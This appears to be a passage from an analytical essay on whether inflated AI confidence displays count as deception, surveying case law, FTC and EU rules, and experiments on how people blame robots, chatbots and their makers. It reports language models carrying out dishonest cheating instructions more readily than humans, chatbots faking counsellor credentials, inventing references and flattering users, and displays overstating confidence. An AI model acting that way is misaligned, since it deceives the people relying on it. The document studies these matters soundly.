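Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with software that one of its directors, Maxime Boonen, had designed almost alone. The software set its prices from other traders' orders, and Boonen had given it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per unit of ether, another cryptocurrency, in case there were too few orders. In April 2017 a mistake at Quoine cut the exchange's own pricing program off from outside market data, which left too few orders on the exchange. The exchange then automatically closed the positions of two customers who had traded with borrowed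 ether by buying ether for them at whatever price was available. In 13 trades they paid B2C2 about 250 times the market rate. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine argued that the customers had bought by mistake and that B2C2 knew it, but no one at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened. According to Oxford Law Blogs (2019), Quoine suggested at trial that the programs be treated as the parties' legal agents. The court declined because this software could only do what its programmers had told it to do. That agrees with the view that a fixed rule cannot be anybody's proxy.

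The Society for Computers and Law's *What is the difference between a cryptocurrency trading platform and a kitchen blender?* quotes the trial judge's comparison of the software with a kitchen blender. With a blender, the relevant knowledge is that of the person who puts in the ingredients and makes it work. With a robot or trading software, it is the programmer's, not that of the person who switches it on.

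A majority of the appeal judges agreed. They called B2C2's program deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output, and looked to the state of mind of the person who programmed it. They asked whether Boonen had known, or should have known, that only a mistaken buyer would accept his price, and whether he was acting to take advantage of that. He was not trying to take advantage of a mistake, but wanted to keep the program running and protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. B2C2 therefore won its claim for breach of contract. One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented and would have asked whether a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have recognised a fundamental error.

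*Quoine* concerned mistakes in contracts, not deceit, but its reasoning suits the hand-set display. The engineer's rule is deterministic, so a court following *Quoine* would look at what he knew and wanted when he wrote it. The majority also counted what a programmer, or whoever runs the program, learns between the programming and the contract, so someone who discovers the other side's mistake and leaves the program running to exploit it cannot rely on their earlier innocence. The designer who receives a customer's records and does nothing would be in a similar position each time a new user believes the 80%. The judges also held that wilful blindness amounts to actual knowledge.

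The fitted case is less certain because an optimiser chooses the values of α and β. The law firm Kingsley Napley commented that the arguments might have been much harder to resolve if the computer had decided the price limits itself. But the appeal judges did not need Boonen to have foreseen the exact mistake, only that kind of mistake. Similarly, a designer who expects her rule to exaggerate may have the relevant knowledge without knowing which figures will be false. A language model that words its confidence differently each time would be harder to fit within this reasoning, because the majority relied on the program's fixed behaviour.

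### The American test for a misleading practice

The hospital's other route is law that does not ask about anybody's state of mind. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on deceptive commercial practices. The FTC (1983) set out its test in a letter to Congress:

- There must be a representation, an omission or a practice that is likely to mislead the consumer.
- The FTC judges this from the viewpoint of a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances. If a company addresses a particular group, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group would react.
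- The representation, omission or practice must be material, which means that it is likely to affect the consumer's conduct or decision about a product.

Dickinson (2026), in *Dark Patterns and Consumer Protection Law for App Makers*, stresses that a design can be unlawfully deceptive by accident. He describes a test in which swapping the "yes" and "no" buttons makes more people join a marketing list because they press the wrong one. A designer who keeps that layout without understanding why it got more sign-ups may break the law even if they meant no harm.

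The adjusted 80% seems to meet the test. The word "confidence" beside a percentage is a specific claim about the tool, and the company knows the figure is wrong when read that way. The FTC would take a dermatologist's training into account, but she could not learn of a hidden rule from her training. Misleading a significant minority of reasonable consumers is enough, and most people who saw the overconfident display in Li, Yang and colleagues' first experiment failed to spot the problem.

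Under the letter, when a message has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one, so an accurate 60% would not necessarily excuse a misleading green badge. If a language model writes "I'm fairly certain", the developer might call this an opinion. But the FTC can act against opinions that are not honestly held, or that people reasonably take as implied statements of fact. Fine print may not correct a misleading headline, so a line in the terms of service would probably not help. Advertisers who make objective claims also imply that they have a reasonable basis for them. A company that believed its figures but never compared them with results could be found deceptive for that reason alone.

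The FTC does not hold companies responsible for every misunderstanding. Its letter quotes an earlier decision that gives the example of people who think all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. A cataloguer who takes an accurate 60% for a poll of art experts makes much the same mistake.

The FTC's letter leaves little room for a developer to argue that its display does no harm because users make better decisions. The letter does say that deception must be to the consumer's detriment, but it counts consumers as injured if they would have chosen differently without the deception, and it calls injury and materiality "different names for the same concept". An adjustment that helps people by changing their decisions is therefore material. When the FTC (2016) restated the test, it required that the practice mislead reasonable consumers and be material to them, and did not mention detriment separately.

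The developer has a better argument that the cataloguer's decision doesn't count, because the test concerns conduct towards a product and that decision is about a painting. But the 1983 letter says that material information can affect conduct other than a purchase, and gives the example of inaccurate instructions for fitting a Volkswagen oil filter. Deciding how far to rely on a tool seems similar to fitting a filter. Even so, the FTC chooses which cases to bring, and a display that improved most people's diagnoses would be an odd priority.

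### Interfaces under Californian and European law

California's privacy law defines a dark pattern as an interface "designed or manipulated with the substantial effect of" undermining a user's autonomy, decision-making or choice. Under the rules of the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA, 2026), a business's intent is a factor but does not by itself decide whether an interface is a dark pattern. An interface that undermines choice by accident is still a dark pattern if the business knows about the effect and does not remedy it. *Avoiding Dark Patterns* (2024), by the agency's enforcement staff, says that dark patterns are "about effect, not intent".

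However, the detailed rules cover only how businesses handle privacy requests and ask for consent to use personal information. A false countdown clock beside a consent button would break them, and any consent a business obtained that way would be void. They would not cover a false confidence figure about a painting, but they might apply if an app showed "90% match for you", when its own estimate was 60%, beside a privacy setting to persuade people to share their data.

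The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, one of several overlapping EU laws, protects consumers against misleading and aggressive selling. Trzaskowski (2024), in *Manipulation by Design*, emphasises that the directive does not refer to the trader's intent. In the case he cites, the EU's Court of Justice held that a Hungarian cable company's giving a single customer wrong information about when his subscription ended could be a misleading practice. But a misleading practice is unlawful only if it is likely to make the average consumer take a "transactional decision" that he would not otherwise have taken, such as buying something or keeping it. The directive therefore does not cover a cataloguer who labels a canvas Baroque at work, because he is not acting as a consumer or making a transactional decision. An app that used an inflated 80% to persuade a private collector to buy the canvas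 would be a much clearer case.

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act forbids online platforms to design, organise or operate their interfaces in a way that "deceives or manipulates" users or otherwise materially distorts or impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. The act's preamble says that dark patterns can distort or impair this ability "either on purpose or in effect". The ban applies to services that host material from users and spread it to the public, so it would not cover a tool installed in a hospital. It also leaves out practices that the consumer directive or EU data protection law already covers.

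In December 2025, the European Commission issued its first fine under the act, €120 million against the social network X, partly over a design similar to the green badge. Anyone could pay for X's blue tick, which users took as a sign that X had verified the account. The Commission considered this design deceptive, and it did not have to find that anyone at X wanted users to be mistaken.

### What the AI Act prohibits

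Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act comes closest to addressing the adjusted display directly, and it protects everyone, not only consumers. It prohibits AI systems that meet all of these conditions:

- The system uses subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
- The technique has "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
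- It thereby causes them to take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- The decision causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The words "or the effect" mean that nobody has to have aimed at distorting behaviour, but "purposefully", which describes the technique, seems to bring intention back in. The Commission reads this requirement broadly in its February 2025 guidelines. It describes deceptive techniques as presenting false or misleading information with the objective or the effect of deceiving people and influencing their behaviour in a way that undermines their autonomy. It also accepts that a system can learn manipulative techniques in training, for instance from human feedback, without anyone planning it. On that reading, a system's own "I'm fairly certain" could qualify, as could an 80% that an engineer typed in. The guidelines do not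 bind courts, which could give "purposefully" more weight.

The adjusted display plausibly meets the first three conditions. The false 80% is misleading information, the company shows it to influence the cataloguer, and she changes her answer because of it. But the display probably does not meet the harm condition. More accurate cataloguing does nobody significant harm, and even a costly mistake about one canvas may not be serious enough. In its guidelines, the Commission considers a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people give up habits such as smoking, and concludes that it is unlikely to cause significant harm, although giving up may be unpleasant.

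The developer faces more legal risk in medicine. Suppose a tool for assessing suspicious skin lesions raises the displayed confidence of both "benign" and "malignant" results, and a dermatologist who would have ordered a biopsy sends a patient home with a melanoma. Harm to the patient counts even though the doctor was the one misled. The developer could reply that the display prevents more missed cancers than it causes. The article does not mention weighing benefits to some patients against harm to others, so a court would have to decide whether those benefits matter.

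The table shows how these laws would probably treat an inflated display that improves users' decisions on average.

| Law | Must anyone have a guilty mind? | What must the falsehood lead to? | An inflated but helpful 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| English deceit | Yes | A loss to the person who relied on it | Only users who lost by it can sue |
| FTC policy | No | A likely change in conduct or decisions | Probably deceptive |
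| California's privacy rules | No, but intent is a factor | Impaired choice about personal information | Outside the rules |
| EU consumer directive | No | A likely change in a consumer's transaction | Unlawful if it prompts a purchase, for example |
| Digital Services Act, Article 25 | No | Deceived users, or impaired decisions | Covered only on an online platform |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Not to distort behaviour; "purposefully" is open to argument | A changed decision and significant harm | Probably allowed, with more doubt in medicine |

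The EU may add to this list. The Commission has been preparing a Digital Fairness Act to deal with deceptive design, addictive features and unfair personalisation. It held a public consultation on the Act in 2025, and the Commission's work programme scheduled the proposal for the last quarter of 2026. A proposal has no legal force until the European Parliament and the member states' governments adopt it.

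### The company, its executives and its suppliers

None of these laws punishes a machine. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia rejected an attempt to shift responsibility onto one. Jake Moffatt's grandmother had died, and a chatbot on the airline's website told him that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. Another page gave the correct rule, which did not allow this. The airline argued, as the tribunal understood it, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website.

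Moffatt won about 650 Canadian dollars in damages for negligent misrepresentation. He had to show that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate and that he had reasonably relied on it, but not that anyone meant to mislead him. The decision does not bind other courts, but it suggests that an auction house that puts its own name on a decision aid could not blame the software if a client lost money by relying on an inflated figure.

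California's regulator likewise tells businesses to review interfaces that they deploy through outside service providers. If the hospital were judged the same way, buying the display from another company would not excuse it, though it might still have a claim against the seller.

People inside a company can also be liable. In 2023 the FTC sued Amazon, alleging that it had enrolled people in Prime subscriptions without proper consent. As Trzaskowski recounts, the agency also accused it of "knowingly complicated" cancellation. The FTC later added three executives as defendants. Under American case law, executives can be personally liable if they took part in an unlawful practice or had the authority to control it. To make them pay money, the FTC must generally also show that they knew about the misrepresentation, were recklessly indifferent to the truth or deliberately avoided learning it.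 In September 2025 the judge ruled that two of the three would be personally liable for any violations the FTC proved at trial. Amazon settled days later for $2.5 billion without admitting wrongdoing.

For the dermatology company, this approach would focus on the product lead. The FTC might obtain an order against her because she had authority over the display, but it would find it harder to make her pay because she did not know about the rule. An executive who had seen the fitted curve and approved the label "confidence" would face a greater risk of liability.

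The FTC has also tried to hold a toolmaker responsible for what its customers might do. Rytr sold an AI writing assistant that could generate detailed customer reviews from very little information. In 2024 the agency accused it of giving its subscribers the means to deceive, and a final order that December barred it from offering the review service. Two of the five commissioners dissented, including Andrew Ferguson, who objected to treating an AI tool as illegal merely because somebody might use it for fraud. He became the agency's chairman in 2025, and that December the FTC set the order aside. It concluded that the complaint had not met the law's requirements and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation.

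This reversal would matter most to a developer that sells an accurate display with a setting for raising the figures. If the auction house turns the setting up without telling its staff, the house misleads them, and the FTC now seems less likely to pursue the developer for supplying the means. The developer that builds in the 60-to-80 rule is in a weaker position than Rytr was, because the false 80% reaches the cataloguer without anyone at the auction house having to decide anything, whereas Rytr's subscribers had to decide whether to publish a false review.

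## Whom do people blame, and do they deceive more readily through a machine?

Courts and regulators hold the people who made or deployed the software responsible, but ordinary users may not. A cataloguer who learned that someone had inflated the 80% might feel that the tool had lied to her, that its developer had, or that she should have known better. Several experiments have asked people to make such judgments about robots and chatbots. Others have tested whether people cheat more when a machine does the cheating for them.

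### A robot at the reception desk

Kneer (2021), in *Can a Robot Lie?*, tested whether people apply the word "lie" to a machine as readily as to a person. Participants read a story about a hotel manager, Mary, who doesn't want to see anyone while she does paperwork. A guest asks to speak to her, and the receptionist, Ken, replies that she is not in the hotel. Ken was an experienced employee in some versions and an advanced robot in others. In half of the versions Mary was in her office, so Ken's reply was false. In the rest she had gone out without his knowing, so it was accidentally true.

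Kneer preregistered the study, recruited people in the United States online and analysed answers from 333 of them, each of whom had read one version. When the reply was false, 92% said the speaker had lied, whether it was the robot or the human. When the reply was accidentally true, 64% said the robot had lied and 75% said the human had, a difference that could be due to chance. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants blamed the robot about as much as the human.

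Participants also distinguished lying from deceiving. Nearly all of them thought that Ken had actually deceived the guest when the reply was false, but fewer than 20% thought so when it was true. That fits the philosophers' view that deceiving requires success. Judgments of the robot and the human differed clearly only on intention, and only when the reply was accidentally true. In that case, Kneer's regression figures imply that about 97% thought the human had intended to deceive, compared with 78% for the robot.

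The wording of the story weakens any conclusion about real machines. Ken "knows" Mary's habits and "thinks" that she is in her office, and the robot version adds that Ken can make his own decisions. A reader who accepts all this has already granted the robot what the intention-based definitions require. The answers therefore show that people use "lie" consistently for anything that fits the description, but not what people would say about the auction house's tool if someone described it accurately, as a formula that turns 60% into 80%. Kneer notes that context matters. In a study he ran with a colleague, people who accepted a machine's painting as art were still unwilling to say that the machine had wanted to make a painting.

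Kneer's questions were also only about Ken, so participants could not answer that the hotel had deceived the guest by putting such a robot at the desk. He warns that if people blame robots for lying, they may judge the humans who use them, for example in deceptive marketing, too leniently, and he cites experiments he ran with Michael Stuart that found this. Finally, Ken's lie protected Mary's afternoon but did not help the guest, whereas the engineer at least hoped to help the cataloguer.

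### Which kind of robot deception is an inflated figure?

A study of well-meant robot lies does exist, and it uses categories from Danaher, in *Robot Betrayal*, who sorts robot deception by what the misleading signal is about:

- In external state deception, the signal is about the world outside the robot. Danaher's example is a diagnostic robot that misleads a patient about her health to tempt her into treatment she doesn't need.
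- In superficial state deception, the signal suggests that the robot has a capacity or an inner state that it lacks, such as a feeling.
- In hidden state deception, the signal conceals a capacity or state that the robot does have. A robot might turn its eyes away from someone while a concealed camera goes on recording.

An adjusted display is closest to superficial state deception, because the 80% figure overstates the tool's reliability. It is also partly hidden state deception, because it hides the model's estimate of 60%. If the cataloguer takes the figure as a fact about the canvas rather than the tool, she is also misled about the outside world.

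Danaher argues that superficial state deception is usually not deception. We can't look into other people's minds, so we judge their feelings by how they behave, and he thinks we should judge robots the same way. If a robot behaves in every way as though it cares about its owner, the owner has good grounds for treating the care as genuine. But he makes an exception for signals that conflict with the rest of the robot's behaviour. The tool's 80% is such a signal, because anyone can check the answers marked 80% and find that only 60% are right.

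He also requires the misleading signal to serve some ulterior motive, which may be the robot's own or a third party's. He suggests asking the "Cyrano de Bergerac" question of whose motives the robot's signals really serve. In Edmond Rostand's play, Cyrano writes love letters for the handsome Christian to send to Roxane, and she falls in love with a man who doesn't exist. When the engineer sets the display by hand, its signals serve the engineer's motives or his company's, so the engineer corresponds to Cyrano and the display to Christian.

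### Who else deceived?

Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024), in *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, turned Danaher's three kinds of robot deception into stories and gave one to each of 498 people recruited online.

In the external state story, Maria, who has late-stage Alzheimer's disease, asks her care robot when her husband will be home. He died three years ago, but the robot tells her he will be home soon. In the hidden state story, Alex, a guest in a rented house, doesn't know that the robot cleaning it also records video. In the superficial state story, a robot in a shop helps Anita, a worker, carry a couch and says it will be sore tomorrow. Concerned, Anita tells the robot to stop and asks a colleague to take its place.

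Participants said whether the robot's behaviour was deceptive and rated their approval from −100 to 100. The researchers also asked whether anyone else in the story had behaved deceptively, and sorted the explanations.

| | Husband "home soon" (external) | Secret recording (hidden) | "Sore" robot (superficial) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 169 | 161 | 166 |
| Called the robot's behaviour deceptive | 55% | 73% | 55% |
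| Average approval | +23 | −75 | −39 |
| Named nobody else as deceptive | 132 | 32 | 123 |
| Named a programmer or maker | 36 | 16 | 21 |
| Named an owner, manager or family member | 4 | 111 | 4 |

The story about Maria matters most for the engineer's defence that he meant well. Most participants called the robot's lie deceptive, but participants on average approved of it, and the reason they gave most often was that it prevented harm. Ordinary people, like most philosophers, seem to think that deception with a kind motive is still deception, though the motive can excuse it.

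The recording story was the only one in which many participants blamed someone other than the robot, mostly the owner or manager of the house. Rosero and colleagues write in their abstract that people saw this deception as coming more from the designers than from the robot, but by their own counts 111 people named the owner or manager and 16 named the programmer. The story probably explains this, because it mentions a house being rented out and a string of local robberies, which suggest an owner with a reason to record, but never mentions a manufacturer. By the same reasoning, users who discovered an inflated figure might first blame the auction house that gave them the tool, even if only the developer knew about the rule.

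In the story about the sore robot, which involves the kind of deception closest to an adjusted display, about three-quarters of participants named nobody besides the robot as deceptive. This result is too weak to show that users would attribute an inflated 80% to the tool alone. A robot that says it will be sore tomorrow is not much like a percentage on a screen, and 17 people named Anita or her co-workers as deceptive, although none of them had misled anybody. Participants were also asked who "else" had deceived, which implied that the robot had. When asked which behaviour they had been judging, only 60% to 72%, depending on the story, clearly identified the intended one. Each kind of deception also appeared in only one story, so, as the researchers acknowledge, it is unclear whether participants were reacting to the kind of deception or to the story's details.

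The answers show that people can know a person programmed the robot without calling that person a deceiver. Of those who mentioned the programming when discussing the sore robot, 62% named no deceiver other than the robot.

### Blaming the company or the chatbot

With chatbots, people seem to assign more of the responsibility to those behind the machine. Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Banal Deception & Human-AI Ecosystems*, surveyed 220 people in Britain and the United States who had used ChatGPT and said they had received deceptive answers from it. Half held its designers or creators responsible, 21% ChatGPT itself and 10% the users. However, the survey counted oversimplified or outdated answers as deceptive, and these were the two most common complaints, so respondents may have been saying who should fix a faulty product more than who had deceived them.

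In a smaller, more detailed study, *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 34 regular users of language models, all under 30, for an hour or more each. In each of eleven scenarios, every participant compared a manipulative reply with a neutral one, without being told beforehand that the pairs worked this way. Those who found a reply manipulative then said who they thought was responsible.

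Whom participants blamed depended on the scenario. When a chatbot posed as a licensed counsellor and gave a licence number, 22 participants named the company, 8 the model and 2 the user. When a chatbot supported its answer with academic references that it seemed to have made up, 11 named the company, 13 the model and 2 the user. The gap between 11 and 13 is too small to be meaningful in a group this size, but the number naming the company fell by half among the same people. One likely reason is that a fake licence looks like a deliberate choice, while invented references look like a malfunction. One participant said of the first case that "the company should be responsible for this kind of design".

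No scenario tested an overconfident tone by itself. Participants picked it up as a cue in these two scenarios, where it came with false credentials or false sources, so the counts can't show whom they would blame for a plain "I'm fairly certain this is Baroque". If the explanation above is right, they would blame the company for an 80% they knew an engineer had typed in, and would be more inclined to blame the model for its own confident wording. But users who don't know about the rule have no reason to think someone chose the number, and they might treat both the number and the wording as malfunctions.

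Companies may be able to influence whom people blame. One participant thought that the model and the company were both responsible, but that a disclaimer put the company in a "grey area". A line in the terms of service about "optimised" figures might have a similar effect on blame without changing what the cataloguer believes. Others blamed the user for trusting too easily, including six in a scenario where a chatbot flattered someone about their intelligence.

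Shi and colleagues list several limits of their study. The participants were young and judged prepared replies to imaginary people, and each kind of manipulation appeared in only one setting. If a participant saw nothing wrong with either reply, the interviewer explained the manipulation before going on, which may have affected what the participant said next.

### Setting a goal and letting the machine cheat

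If people blame a person less for what he does through a machine, he has a reason to use one. Rosero and colleagues describe experiments they credit to Jonathan Gratch and Nathanael Fast, in which students received harsh feedback while studying for an exam. The students assigned less blame when they believed the feedback came from an agent somebody had programmed beforehand than when they believed a person in another room was giving it live. The engineer who wrote the rule months before the cataloguer saw the 80% would benefit from the same leniency, although the delay doesn't affect whether he deceived her.

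*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) examines the person who instructs the machine. Participants handed a machine a task in which they could profit by cheating. According to Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025), some instructed it by choosing between biased and unbiased training data, and others by giving it a general goal that favoured either profit or honesty.

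People requested more cheating when they could get a dishonest result in these ways, without telling the machine what to do. The preprint *Experimental evidence that delegating to intelligent machines can increase dishonest behaviour* reports that this held whether people chose to delegate or had to. Because it held even for people who had no choice, the increase can't be explained simply by dishonest people choosing to use a machine.

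A designer who fits the display has both of these indirect controls, since she chooses the loss and the recorded responses the optimiser learns from. If designers behave like the participants, some who would refuse to write a rule that overstates the tool's confidence would accept the same overstatement from an optimiser. Adjusted displays would then be more common, and perhaps more exaggerated, where teams fit them than where teams set them by hand.

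The comparison is limited because the participants stood to gain from cheating, whereas the designer may want only to help cataloguers, though her company could gain from a tool whose advice people follow. Someone who tells a machine to favour profit over honesty also knows that he is choosing between them. A designer who sets an objective that rewards only the user's accuracy never faces that choice, so she can reach the same result without having preferred dishonesty. This makes her less like a cheat and easier to lead into inflating the figures. A company could restore the choice by adding a second term to the objective, which penalises displayed figures that differ from the actual rate of right answers. Somebody would then have to decide how heavily to weight it, and a decision to set the weight to zero could be traced to that person.

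Köbis and colleagues also compared how machines and people responded to dishonest instructions written in ordinary language. People didn't consistently ask machines to cheat more often than they asked human agents. But language models were far more likely than human agents to carry out wholly unethical instructions. When told to cheat only partly, the models sometimes missed the nuance and behaved more dishonestly than the humans did, according to Scientific American.

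A manager who wants inflated figures is less likely to meet resistance if she asks a language model to write the display code than if she asks an engineer, who may object, ask why or quietly do something milder. Explicit prohibitions written for the task reduced the models' compliance but usually didn't end it. A company that forbids its coding model to overstate confidence would therefore still need to compare the displayed figures with results.

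### What ordinary judgments can settle

None of these studies asked people about a confidence figure that somebody had altered. The nearest evidence comes from an experiment by Li, Yang and colleagues, in which participants trusted an AI less after learning that it was overconfident. The experiment measured trust and accuracy, but not blame.

Researchers could test this directly without much difficulty. They could tell participants that a cataloguer saw 80% when the model's estimate was 60%, and that she changed her answer as a result. Different groups would read that an engineer had typed in the adjustment rule, that an optimiser had found it or that a language model had produced its own wording. Another group would read instead that the display showed an accurate 60% with a green badge added by a designer. Some participants would read that cataloguers did better with the display and others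 that they did worse. Participants would then say whether anyone had deceived the cataloguer, who it was and, separately, how much blame each party deserved, with "nobody" among the possible answers. Deception and blame need separate questions because people can blame a careless hospital without thinking that it deceived its doctors.

The results would matter for the definitions, because philosophers who define deception are mostly trying to capture what people ordinarily mean by the word. If most people said that a display deceives even when its designer honestly believed the figures, that would count against the intention-based definitions as accounts of ordinary usage. Kneer's findings offer some support for one part of those definitions, since his participants didn't think that Ken had deceived a guest who ended up with a true belief, whatever Ken had intended. Surveys could also establish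 how users read a percentage labelled "confidence", which determines whether a displayed 80% is false.

People's judgments can't establish whether a machine has intentions. Kneer replies that this matters little in practice, because people treat robots according to their everyday theory of other minds, whatever stricter accounts of intention require. That is a good reason to study how users will react. But a company can shape their reaction by giving the software a name, a face or a first-person voice, and it would be odd if such changes could make the program the deceiver instead of the engineer.

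Danaher says that experiments on how people judge robots describe the attitudes people have, not the attitudes they ought to have. Shi and colleagues take a similar position on their own results, concluding that accountability should rest with human organisations even though many of their participants blamed the model.

Lay judgments are also limited by what people know. Rosero and colleagues' participants had to guess who had set the robot to record Alex, and most guessed the owner. A cataloguer who has only seen the screen is in the same position. She might first blame the tool, then the auction house when she learns who bought the tool, then the engineer when someone shows her the line of code that adds 1 to the log-odds, even though the person who deceived her has not changed.
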